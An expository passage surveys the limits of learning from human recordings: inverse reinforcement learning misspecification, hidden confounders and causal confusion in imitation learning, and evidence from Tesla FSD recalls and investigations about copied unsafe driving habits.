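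The added rewards cancel only if the program assumes the person's actual discount rate. If the program assumes 0.99 and the person's rate is 0.98, each arrival in $s'$ leaves an unwanted reward of $0.01 \times \Phi(s')$. With $\Phi = 1{,}000$ for some street corner, that is 10 points per visit, which could outweigh everything the person cares about. However small the gap between the two rates, a large enough $\Phi$ makes the error large. Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for programs that are slightly wrong about how actions change the world.

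They also showed that opposite rewards can produce very similar behaviour. Someone who chooses tea 50.1% of the time appears to prefer tea, and someone who chooses it 49.9% of the time appears to prefer coffee, but no realistic amount of footage would be enough to distinguish the two. Their measure of distance between rewards counts mistaking one preference for the other as an enormous error, although a person so close to indifferent would hardly mind getting the wrong drink.

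These worst-case results show that the program would go badly wrong for some rewards, but not that ordinary human goals are among them. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the rewards the program considers, for instance by ruling out huge values of $\Phi$, might avoid the problem as long as the true reward is still included.

A program with the wrong behavioural model may give no warning of the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that such a program still returns a well-defined reward, which may differ from the person's own. The noisy-choice model can reproduce any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the model is correct.

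### Adding assumptions or other evidence

One response is to put known human biases into the model of the person. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate describe work on people who avoid risks and on people who discount the future unevenly, so that a one-day delay matters more to them today than it would next month. They also report experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model caused large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate one reduced them. Improving the model is therefore still worthwhile, even though small mistakes in it can be disastrous in theory.

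Recent work relaxes other assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still learning, whereas most earlier methods assume that a person's habits stay the same. This approach suits recordings of ordinary life, where somebody may be assembling a wardrobe for the first time and fit the second door better than the first. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) allows people to look further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works with a set of possible rewards when none of the demonstrators is perfect.

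A program could instead learn the behavioural model from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the model and the reward in separate steps, and ran into considerable practical difficulties. Learning both at once from the same recordings brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

Watching people in several environments can remove some of the ambiguity about rewards, but only if the program already has the right model of how they choose. Evidence from outside the behaviour, such as asking people which of two outcomes they prefer, is more useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that, under an assumed model of choice, the reward can be identified exactly if researchers know of a policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation. When the footage shows strangers, researchers can't ask them, so somebody else has to supply that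 information. The strangers' choices also depended on their beliefs, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) notes that behaviour only partly reveals those too.

### Acting and teaching

People who know that someone is learning from them behave differently. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had 60 people cross a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Stepping on a tile was either safe or lost the participant two points, depending on its colour, and participants knew which colours were safe. Half of them only had to reach the goal. The others were told that another person would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the participant's own bonus.

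People who were just crossing took efficient routes. Those who were teaching made detours over every safe colour and walked in loops to show which colours were safe. They retraced their steps 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which did not account for teaching, inferred the value of the colours more accurately from the teachers' routes than from the others'.

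An efficient route often avoids the very places an observer would like to know about. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is forbidden, everyone keeps to the pavement. If it is allowed, someone who is just going somewhere is equally likely to use either, while a teacher makes a point of using the grass. Suppose the robot begins by thinking that both rules are equally likely and then sees someone on the pavement. If the person is just going somewhere, the probability that the grass is allowed is

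$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times 1} = \tfrac13.$$

If the person is teaching, the probability that the grass is allowed is zero. A robot that mistakes a passer-by for a teacher will therefore be certain that the grass is forbidden, when there is still a one in three chance that it isn't. The opposite mistake only leaves the robot less sure than it could have been.

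Milli and Dragan proved that the first of these mistakes is never the less harmful one when the person and the robot share the same goal. Let $H_T$ be a person who teaches and $H_L$ one who merely acts, and let $R_T$ and $R_L$ be robots that expect teaching and mere acting. Their joint success $U$ satisfies

$$U(H_T,R_T) \ge U(H_T,R_L) \ge U(H_L,R_L) \ge U(H_L,R_T).$$

The proof takes three steps. By definition, $R_T$ is the best learner for a teacher, and a teacher does at least as well with $R_L$ as someone who is merely acting does. $R_L$ is the best learner for someone who is merely acting.

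Milli and Dragan tested both kinds of robot on the data from Ho and colleagues' tile experiment. As expected, the robot built on the assumption that people are teaching did worst with people who were just crossing the grid. It also did slightly worse than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference could have been due to chance. One reason is that people don't all teach as the model predicts. The teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the teaching group. Milli and Dragan also proved that a model can predict people's behaviour more accurately and yet be worse for inferring their goals, so a model that fit the recordings better might not have solved the problem.

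Nobody in traffic footage is teaching, but online video and paid head-camera recordings mix teaching with ordinary activity. A cook is teaching when holding the pan up to the lens, but probably not when wiping the worktop between shots. It is safer to assume by default that people are not teaching, although a system that does so will learn less from those who were trying to help.

### Doing better than the people recorded

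A learner can improve on poor demonstrators if somebody says which recordings are better. Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2019, called T-REX. Given two recordings $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, it trains a reward function so that the total reward of each predicts which one the judge prefers:

$$P(\tau_j \text{ is better than } \tau_i) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)} + e^{R(\tau_j)}}.$$

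This applies the noisy-choice model to the judge's choices instead of the demonstrator's. The demonstrators can all be bad at the task, as long as the judge can tell who was worse. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise the learned reward. Suppose a judge ranks recordings of people stacking plates, and the higher-ranked stacks wobble less. If the learned reward function penalises wobbling, the policy can learn to build a steadier stack than anyone in the recordings.

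But the recordings don't confirm that the learned reward is still right for performance better than the best of them. If the better stackers happened to work in brighter kitchens, the reward may partly be for good lighting, and a policy that pursues it hard enough will seek brighter light. To discover the mistake, the judge would have to compare some of the policy's own attempts.

D-REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't need anyone to rank the demonstrations. It first trains a policy by behaviour cloning, then makes it act with increasing amounts of random noise, and assumes that the noisier attempts are worse. This can produce any number of ranked examples. The cloned policy must be reasonably good, however, because noise might improve a policy that always drives onto the kerb.

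Both methods also require an environment in which the learner can practise. Beliaev and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring ILEED, which learns from the recordings alone. A simulator is adequate for driving through a roundabout, but no simulator lets a robot practise everything that people do in kitchens.

Ranking is useful for recordings of people who weren't demonstrating because a judge can do it years later without consulting them, and T-REX doesn't require a record of their actions. But the judge needs to know what they were trying to do. A driver moving slowly past a row of parked cars may be timid or may be looking for a space. A judge who ranks that drive below a faster one has decided what the driver should have wanted, and the policy will learn the judge's preference.

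## What the person knew that the recording leaves out

A camera may miss what a driver was responding to, even when we know what the driver wanted. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing, and an approaching driver goes ahead only if the pedestrian waves the car through, which happens half the time. In footage from a camera across the junction, the pedestrian's hand is a few blurred pixels, so every encounter looks the same until the car goes or stops.

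A policy trained on this footage by behaviour cloning gets one observation $o$ with two different responses. It learns

$$\pi(\text{go} \mid o) = P(\text{wave}) \times 1 + P(\text{no wave}) \times 0 = \tfrac12,$$

so it goes half the time, exactly as often as the drivers did. But the drivers' choices depended on the wave, and the policy's choices don't.

| Share of all encounters | Goes after a wave | Goes without a wave |
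|---|---|---|
| Recorded drivers | 50% | 0% |
| Copying policy | 25% | 25% |

In a quarter of encounters, the policy drives at someone who has not waved. The wave is a hidden confounder, a factor missing from the recording that influences both what the recorded person does and how it turns out. Unlike compounding error, this failure can occur at the policy's first decision.

More footage of the same kind doesn't help. With 100 recorded encounters, the estimate of how often drivers go will typically be off by about five percentage points, and with a million by about 0.05. As the estimate approaches 50%, the rate of dangerous crossings approaches 25%. A policy that always chooses the most common action can be worse. If 60% of pedestrians wave, it always goes, including in the 40% of encounters without a wave.

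Stopping every time would be safe, but nothing in the footage would train the policy to do so, since every recorded driver who went had permission. A test on held-out footage would not reveal the problem either, because the policy already predicts the drivers' choices as well as any policy could from these images.

### Treating an action as evidence

A policy with a memory can also wrongly treat its own earlier actions as evidence of what the pedestrian did. Many policies are sequence models, which predict the next item from everything that came before, including earlier actions. In the footage, every driver who has started across saw the pedestrian wave, so a moving car is strong evidence of a wave. When the policy is driving, the car may be moving only because the policy picked "go" at random, so its movement is no longer evidence that the pedestrian waved.

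Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. They explain it by the difference between conditioning on an action and intervening. Conditioning treats the action as something the model has observed an informed person do:

$$P(\text{wave} \mid \text{go}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

Intervening, written $\text{do}(\text{go})$, treats the action as a choice made without knowledge of the wave. It therefore leaves the probability of a wave unchanged:

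$$P(\text{wave} \mid \text{do}(\text{go})) = P(\text{wave}) = \tfrac12.$$

Suppose the pedestrian now steps off the kerb, and that 10% of pedestrians who waved do this, compared with 80% of those who didn't. If the model treats its own action as an intervention, the probability that the pedestrian waved falls to $0.1/(0.1+0.8)$, or about 11%, and the car should brake. If the model conditions on the action, the probability stays at 100%. Even if the recorded drivers had gone in 1% of the cases where nobody waved, conditioning would still give a probability of 93%.

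Ortega and colleagues illustrated the effect with five simulated gambling machines, one of which paid out more often than the others. The recorded expert usually chose that machine. In two of three short runs, a model that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three runs. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes how a language model can make the same mistake by naming someone as an author and then using its own sentence as evidence for what to write next.

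The proposed correction, counterfactual teaching, lets the policy act and keeps its action in the history. An expert who knows the hidden fact then says what they would have done, and training raises the probability of that answer. Over many encounters, the policy learns not to treat its own earlier choices as evidence about the hidden fact. The procedure resembles DAgger, which also asks an expert about situations the learner has reached.

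Recordings alone do not allow this. If the policy stops where the recorded driver went, the rest of the clip shows the result of a different action. Switching to a clip in which the driver stopped doesn't work, because the pedestrian in that clip had not waved. Ortega and colleagues stress that this is "not a problem of data sparsity", since it would remain even if the dataset contained every possible sequence. Somebody has to add assumptions about the hidden cause, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem how to do this in training.

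Treating actions as interventions also does not change the policy's first decision. It still starts across without permission in a quarter of encounters, but it can now respond properly when the pedestrian steps out.

### Causal confusion

A policy can also fail because it has too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy whose camera image includes the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. On the road, it brakes only if the light is on, but the light comes on only when it brakes, so it never starts braking. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to use the pedestrian in front of the car instead, and drives well.

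Here the recording does contain the real cause of the braking, but the policy relies on a by-product of the action, which is easier to use. Previous actions often provide such clues. If a driver switches between braking and not braking every five seconds, and the policy chooses an action ten times a second, repeating the last action is correct 98% of the time. But a policy that only repeats its last action will never start to brake.

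To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks: a car that must climb a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. They added the previous action to the policy's input, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. For comparison, they replaced the number with random noise or left out the symbol. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those given the extra clue needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, adding the clue made the policy predict the expert better but play worse.

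De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Giving a policy the car's past positions improved its predictions but roughly halved the distance it drove and nearly doubled its collisions, from 3.38 to 6.49.

Their remedy trains one network to act with any subset of its inputs, then tries out subsets to find the best one. It can compare them by the total reward each earns in the simulator or by how well each agrees with an expert's answers. On the hill and hopping tasks, a few dozen trial runs recovered most of the lost performance. With trial runs, the method also matched the policy without the clue in two of the three Atari games, but asking an expert did not work in any of them. The researchers had planted the clues themselves and left more realistic settings to later work.

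*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that causal confusion is another case of the mismatch between recorded situations and those the policy gets into, made worse because the policy's decisions feed back into its inputs. The paper shows that practice in a simulator can reduce the confusion in many cases without asking the expert anything more. This account fits the brake light example, because the light stops being a reliable sign of danger as soon as the policy is driving. It doesn't explain the pedestrian example, where the policy goes wrong in exactly the situation the drivers faced.

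### When imitation is still possible

Some hidden causes are harmless. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when a learner can match a demonstrator's results despite them. It must have access to some set of facts $Z$ that leaves the demonstrator's choice uninformative about the outcome, apart from what the action itself brings about. If $X$ is the action and $Y$ the outcome, the condition is

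$$(Y \perp X \mid Z)_{\mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}}}.$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "gives no information about", and $\mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}}$ is a diagram of causes and effects with the action's effects removed. When the condition holds, the policy should copy how often the demonstrator took each action given $Z$. When no set $Z$ meets the condition, the recordings and the diagram are not enough to guarantee a policy that does as well as the demonstrator.

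The crossing fails this test, because a passenger who couldn't see the pedestrian would still learn something about the danger from the driver's decision to stop. If a driver chose between two equally safe lanes according to a mood the recording didn't capture, the passenger would learn nothing about safety from the choice, and an imitator that picked a lane at random would do just as well. Imitation would also be possible at the crossing if everyone who waved, and nobody else, stepped back from the kerb and the camera could detect the step.

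In an example from Zhang and colleagues, drone footage of motorways shows the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind also uses. In their simplified version, the driver always scores 1, while a policy that perfectly copies the relationship between the visible facts and the driver's actions averages 0.5.

In another experiment, the tail light affected the driver's action but no longer affected the outcome directly. A policy that used only the speed of the car in front reproduced the drivers' results almost exactly, with a difference of 0.002 between the two distributions of outcomes. Adding the braking of a car on the left, which the recording also showed, raised the difference to 0.29. That car responded to both the tail light and the weather, and the weather also affected the outcome. Once the policy took that braking into account, the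 driver's response to the tail light became a clue to the weather.

Even when the condition fails, the recorded frequencies are sometimes enough to find a policy with the same overall results. This can work if the action affects the outcome only through an intermediate effect that the recording shows. But both approaches need a diagram of what causes what, and nobody can confirm from footage that the diagram includes every hidden cause. Someone who didn't know about the wave would leave it out and wrongly conclude that copying was safe.

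The first algorithms based on this theory suited only short tasks with few variables. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extended the theory to longer tasks. Its methods sometimes outperformed the demonstrator in test environments where ordinary imitation learned nothing useful.

### Matching what the demonstrator and the learner know

The most direct remedy is to record what the person responded to. *RAIL* (2026) suggests how much this can help. In four simulated tasks where the teacher had more information than the learner, behaviour cloning, DAgger and two other methods failed. When the researchers removed the mismatch, all four methods matched or came close to the teacher.

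At the crossing, a sharper camera would help only if software could also interpret the hand gesture. Bossen (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, tested general-purpose models that describe images in words. Their F1 scores for classifying traffic gestures were between 0.14 and 0.39, compared with 0.70 for a baseline using experts' descriptions. Newer models may do better, but nobody can add a sensor to existing footage. Cameras also don't record a driver's memories or the forces a person feels.

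Engineers who control the demonstrator can instead limit what it knows. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) uses the CARLA driving simulator, where the usual demonstrator is a program with perfect information about every road user. It brakes for pedestrians the learner's cameras can't see and leaves very small gaps because it knows exactly how fast everyone is moving. The researchers made it ignore road users and traffic lights outside the cameras' view, slow down in the dark and leave more room.

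The demonstrator drove about as well as before, but a learner of the same design, trained on the same amount of its driving, improved from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on routes of about two kilometres. On much shorter routes, the score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The change combined a narrower view with more cautious driving, so the test does not show how much each contributed.

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025), operators guided a robot to insert a peg without being able to see the shape of the hole, so they had to feel their way. The policy trained on their demonstrations still received the full images. It handled new shapes better than a policy trained on fully informed operators, because its training data included examples of how to find missing information. This method requires limiting what people can see while they act, so it can't be applied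 to existing recordings of drivers.

### Interaction and questions to an expert

A policy that can act during training may be able to discover the hidden fact. At the crossing, it could creep forward and watch whether the pedestrian stays put. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, proved that methods which practise in the environment or question an expert can eventually match the demonstrator's average performance. This requires that the history comes to reveal the hidden fact and that early mistakes are recoverable. Hitting a pedestrian is not a recoverable mistake, so the policy has to practise in a simulator. The simulator must include pedestrians who wave and react, and their behaviour can't be modelled from traffic footage that doesn't show the waves.

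Swamy and colleagues also tested policies on a simulated running robot whose target speed only the expert knew. The learner received a signal indicating whether it was running too fast or too slowly. A behaviour-cloning policy performed worse when given the last five steps of history, but DAgger did not show the same sharp decline.

The expert has to know the hidden fact when asked, because someone who labels the blurred footage later has no more information than the policy. An expert who knows too much can also be a poor teacher. In *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), a simulated teacher is given the position of every box, so it never demonstrates looking around for one. The learner needs to do this because its view is narrow.

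*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) trains a separate model to infer what the expert knew. The paper proves that recordings alone can be enough under strong assumptions, but its practical method also uses data from exploring the environment.

### Memory

Memory helps when the missing fact was visible earlier, as when the camera recorded the wave before a van blocked its view. But a longer history also contains more misleading clues. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, measured both effects on a real two-armed robot. The tasks required it to remember, for example, which drawers it had already searched. One policy used only the current images, another used past images taken at regular intervals, and a third used a few key moments selected by a vision-language model, such as when the robot opened a drawer.

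| Task | Current images only | Regular past images | Key moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a key in drawers | 11.1% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 65.0% |
| Swapping mugs | 0.0% | 5.0% | 60.0% |
| Sorting and restacking a puzzle | 6.5% | 21.0% | 56.0% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 53.6% |

With regular past images, the robot sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows when its gripper was empty. In a simulated password-entry task, the researchers trained the policy to keep count of the buttons it had pressed. It counted better on recordings of the expert, but on its own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and its success rate from 56% to 19%. The researchers conclude that the demonstrations covered too few of the histories that a robot produces when it makes mistakes.

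More data can therefore help with this problem. On the mug task, extra demonstrations at first made the policy with regular past images worse, but with enough of them it did as well as the policy that used key moments. More footage would not help with the wave, because none of it would show the hand.

### How much remains in large systems

Nguyen and colleagues' best driving policy, which had more data, more sensors and better route information, completed 86.8% of short routes without an infraction, compared with 96.6% for the demonstrator. On the two-kilometre routes, the policy scored 62 and the demonstrator 73. They attribute the remaining gap largely to compounding error and similar limits of behaviour cloning, but did not measure how much of it came from missing information. They leave open whether their approach works with human demonstrators.

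Misleading clues remain a problem for driving models. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that a model can get competitive scores without any view of the road, using only the car's own motion and its navigation instructions. The paper calls such shortcuts an open challenge and adds that standard driving scores cannot show whether newer models that use language have overcome them.

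Large robot datasets have the same weakness. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes it to combining many smaller datasets, each with little variety and little in common with the others. If one laboratory films only drawers against a white wall and another films only cups against a grey one, a policy trained on both can base its movement on the colour of the wall.

*CUPID* (2025) showed this kind of failure on a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf. The correct movement depended on whether another book lay on top, but in the demonstrations a white background coincided with a horizontal pull. The robot succeeded in only 44% of attempts, often pulling horizontally and making the upper book fall. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that success rose to 84% after the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible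 and rebalanced the data.

That repair was possible because the recordings showed the book on top. None of these driving and robot tests measures what happens when a policy learns from everyday human video that leaves out the deciding fact entirely. To measure that, researchers would need a second record of what the people knew, such as footage from a close-up camera at the crossing.

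## How unsafe behaviour reaches a deployed system

People knowingly take risks, so a recording can set a bad example even when it includes everything the driver knew. Someone who rolls through a stop sign has usually seen it. Behaviour cloning gives that driver's action as much weight as anyone else's, so a policy trained on enough such drivers will roll through stop signs too. Careful people seldom show how to recover from a serious mistake, which can leave a policy trained on their recordings unprepared for one. And because anyone can upload a video, somebody may tamper with the examples.

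Much of the public evidence concerns driver-assistance systems, because regulators collect complaints and crash reports about them. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises. Its recent versions learned largely from Tesla's customers, who were not driving to teach a machine. The main difficulty here is how those customers drove, rather than missing action labels, since a car can record its own steering and pedals.

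### How many people stop at stop signs

In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, streamed a drive in a car running version 12 of FSD. According to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023), Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the software team, said that only 0.5% of people really stop at stop signs. The figure came from Tesla's own data and must depend on how strictly the company defined a stop, since most onlookers would say that a car creeping forward at 1 km/h had stopped.

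If the figure is right, a policy that reproduced people's choices would stop fully at one sign in 200, and a policy that always took the most common action would never do so. Developers could give full stops more weight in training. For full stops to make up 99% of the total, each would have to count $w$ times as much as a rolling stop, where

$$\frac{0.005\,w}{0.005\,w + 0.995} = 0.99, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w \approx 19{,}700.$$

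Discarding the recordings of rolling stops would leave an unusual set of drives. People are most likely to stop completely when another car is crossing or a pedestrian is in the road. A policy trained only on those drives gets few examples of stopping at empty junctions, where drivers are most tempted to roll through. It may learn to stop for traffic instead of for the sign.

Skipped precautions are harder to filter out than speeding or rolling stops. A program can find speeding cars by measuring their speed, but to find a carpenter who didn't check that a saw was unplugged, it must identify when a check was due. The check also rarely changes the outcome, because the saw is nearly always unplugged already. A judge comparing two recordings of the same job may therefore prefer the one without the check because it is quicker.

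### The rolling stops that Tesla recalled in 2022

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because FSD could take them through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. It would be easy to take this for a machine copying its human teachers, but Tesla's engineers had programmed it. The company's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. It describes a "rolling stop" feature that Tesla released in October 2020 and that worked only under these conditions:

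- The feature was switched on in the FSD profile settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was good enough.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The engineers may have had human drivers in mind when they designed the feature, but the filing gives no reason for the design. Tesla disabled the feature in a software update, as *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* also explains to owners, but a habit learned from video can't be turned off this way.

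A larger recall followed in February 2023, covering 362,758 cars. Fortune (2023) reported that FSD could go straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely and break speed limits. This recall also came before version 12. Musk said version 11 still contained more than 300,000 lines of C++ code, including explicit instructions for handling roundabouts. So neither recall is good evidence that a car had learned bad habits from people.

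### What changed when the system learned from people

Version 12 of Tesla's system is better evidence. Musk said it had no line of code that made the car stop at a stop sign, and that it learned to drive from video of people driving. Kothari reports that during the streamed drive, the car slowed at one stop sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. Tesla had already given the system special training to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it.

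Tesla's developers had once programmed a rolling stop, and now they had to train one away. The car's behaviour fits a copied habit well, since it learned from people who rarely stop completely and it did much as they do. But this was a single stop, and a car that misjudged the position of the line would have looked the same.

Tesla published more systematic results in *Article 39*, its safety case for European approval. Between June and November 2025, safety drivers took FSD along fixed routes in six cities and intervened when they thought it necessary for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. They intervened in 191 of 2,707 tests at stop signs, or 7.1%, compared with about 1% of all tests. FSD may again have been copying the human habit of rolling through stop signs, but the published results don't separate rolling stops from signs that the system failed to notice, and tests of avoiding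 bus lanes had almost the same failure rate.

Tesla tries to choose good examples. Greenspun (2023) quotes a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk about how the company graded its customers' video. Musk told the graders to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and only those clips went into training. This should remove a lot of reckless driving, but it's less likely to remove habits that few passengers would mark a driver down for, such as a slow roll through an empty junction.

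Some labellers said Tesla went further and told them to ignore signs banning U-turns and right turns on red, because it wanted the system to drive like a human. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarises their claims from a Business Insider report based on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla workers. If their accounts are accurate, the resulting violations would reflect a choice by the company as much as the habits of its customers.

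A self-driving car may break a rule because an engineer programmed it to, because a grader approved of people doing it, or because nobody noticed the habit in the training footage. A bystander can't tell which of these happened. To find out whether particular clips caused the violation, somebody would have to retrain the system without them, which outsiders can't do.

### Speeding

FSD's speeding is even harder to attribute, because the driver can ask for it. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) lists the American driving modes as Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. In Europe, drivers can instead set an offset above the legal limit, which allows the car to drive faster, though it doesn't always do so. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, puts the maximum offset at 50%, although the car cannot exceed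 120 km/h on a motorway.

Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla labellers for an investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026). Five said that clips of Full Self-Driving (FSD) regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and managers treated it as a low priority. One described cars exceeding the limit by 20 to 30 miles per hour after Tesla introduced the Mad Max driving mode. Another reported a car driving at 60 miles per hour in a 25-mile-per-hour zone. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not answer its detailed questions.

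FSD can also imitate the cars around it during a drive. In *Article 39*, Tesla asks permission for the system to exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic. To support the request, the company examined 708 moments when a car was doing this in Europe and excluded those at low speed. The car was going faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it in only 12 of the remaining 680.

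FSD was therefore rarely speeding more than the drivers around it. But Tesla selected only moments when the car was already over the limit, so the sample can't show how often FSD speeds. It also doesn't show that the speed was safe. If most drivers on a 60 km/h road are doing 75, a car that matches them does 75 too, and nobody has first checked whether those drivers are driving well.

The sources show that users' settings and surrounding traffic can make FSD speed, but not how much of its speeding comes from habits in the training video. The Star's *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) describes emails in which regulators in five northern European countries worried about the system's tendency to speed, whatever the cause. Traficom adds that speeding is "very common in Finland", so drivers there may well use the offset to speed.

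### What the American investigations establish

NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD's traffic violations in October 2025. Its opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2.88 million cars. An older investigation deals with fog, glare and other conditions that reduce visibility, and NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. In October 2026 the agency began to consider a petition about driverless Tesla taxis, which it summarises in *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

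| Subject | Opened | Incidents listed | Crashes | People hurt or killed | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic violations | October 2025 | 58 | 14 | 23 injured | Still active in May 2026 |
| Reduced visibility | October 2024 | 9 | 9 | 1 injured, 1 killed | Engineering analysis |
| Speeding in school zones | October 2026 | 4 | 0 | None | Decision on the petition due around 21 January 2027 |

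The traffic-violations case has grown since it opened. Asianet Newsable reports that by December 2025 NHTSA knew of 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four media reports. That month, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked Tesla about the system's ability to detect and respond to signals, signs and lane markings. It later gave the company until 13 April 2026 to answer part of the request (NHTSA, 2026).

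The opening document doesn't attribute the violations to training, and some of its details are evidence against copied habits as the main cause. The most common reports are of cars entering junctions against a red light or moving into lanes of oncoming traffic. At least some of the cars stopped fully at the red light and then drove on. Careful drivers seldom do that, so clips of it should be rare in footage that Tesla has graded. Several incidents also happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. This repetition suggests that the system was misreading something there, such as which signal applied to its lane.

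The school-zone case could reveal more about the cause of speeding because nobody in a driverless taxi is supervising it, although Tesla could still have programmed the taxis to go faster than the signs allow. So far the speeding is only an allegation, supported by three social media videos. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, notes that NHTSA has 120 days from receiving the petition to grant or deny it, and that granting it would start a formal defect investigation.

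A system that breaks traffic laws may still crash less often than people do. Tesla reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. But people supervised FSD and chose when to use it, and Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for weather, traffic or time of day. Reuters also found that an earlier claim of ten times the distance between crashes dropped to about three times when a researcher counted the same kind of crash on both sides, and the comparison still had other flaws.

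### Why recordings contain few recoveries

Removing bad driving from the examples can also remove examples of recovering from mistakes. Suppose a driver drifts towards the edge of the road, notices and steers smoothly back. A grader looking for excellent driving may reject the clip because of the drift, and the policy then has one fewer example of the correction it will need when it drifts.

Such examples are scarce to begin with, because competent people avoid trouble. Then people decide what to record or post, and developers decide what to keep. If $N$ is the number of times people do a task, the number of recoveries that reach the training set is

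$$n = N\,p\,q\,r,$$

where $p$ is the chance that something goes wrong and the person puts it right, $q$ is the chance that somebody keeps and shares the recording, and $r$ is the chance that it survives cleaning.

Suppose cups slip in one lift out of 1,000, people post recordings of a tenth of those slips, and data cleaning removes half of those recordings. Then 100,000 lifts produce only five examples of someone catching a slipping cup. A new robot might fumble one cup in ten, so it would face 10,000 slips in 100,000 lifts, with five examples to learn from.

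People also don't select recordings at random. Spectacular accidents attract viewers, so a video of a skid may be easier to find online than one of a cook who noticed that the oven was off and started again. Popular videos of skids are also more likely to show a crash than a correction that prevented one.

Automatic data cleaning can make the shortage worse. ViBe discarded tracks with collisions, and several robot projects keep only clips in which software can follow the hands. Hands are probably hardest to follow when someone lunges for a falling object, which would be one of the more useful moments to keep.

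Tesla has enough customers to collect rare events, and it says its training clips include critical situations that most drivers never meet. It also pays trained operators to demonstrate, and their "Golden Manual" driving in Europe comes to nearly two million miles. Because these operators are skilled and are demonstrating deliberately, their driving should contain fewer bad habits than customers' driving and probably fewer mistakes to recover from.

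### Failures in unfamiliar situations

During Musk's 2023 demonstration, the car was waiting at a red light to go straight on. When the left-turn light went green, the car started to move, and Musk had to intervene. Vice reports that his remedy was to give the network more video of traffic lights. That might work if the system had seen too few junctions of this kind. More video of ordinary drivers would not correct rolling stops, because ordinary drivers make them too.

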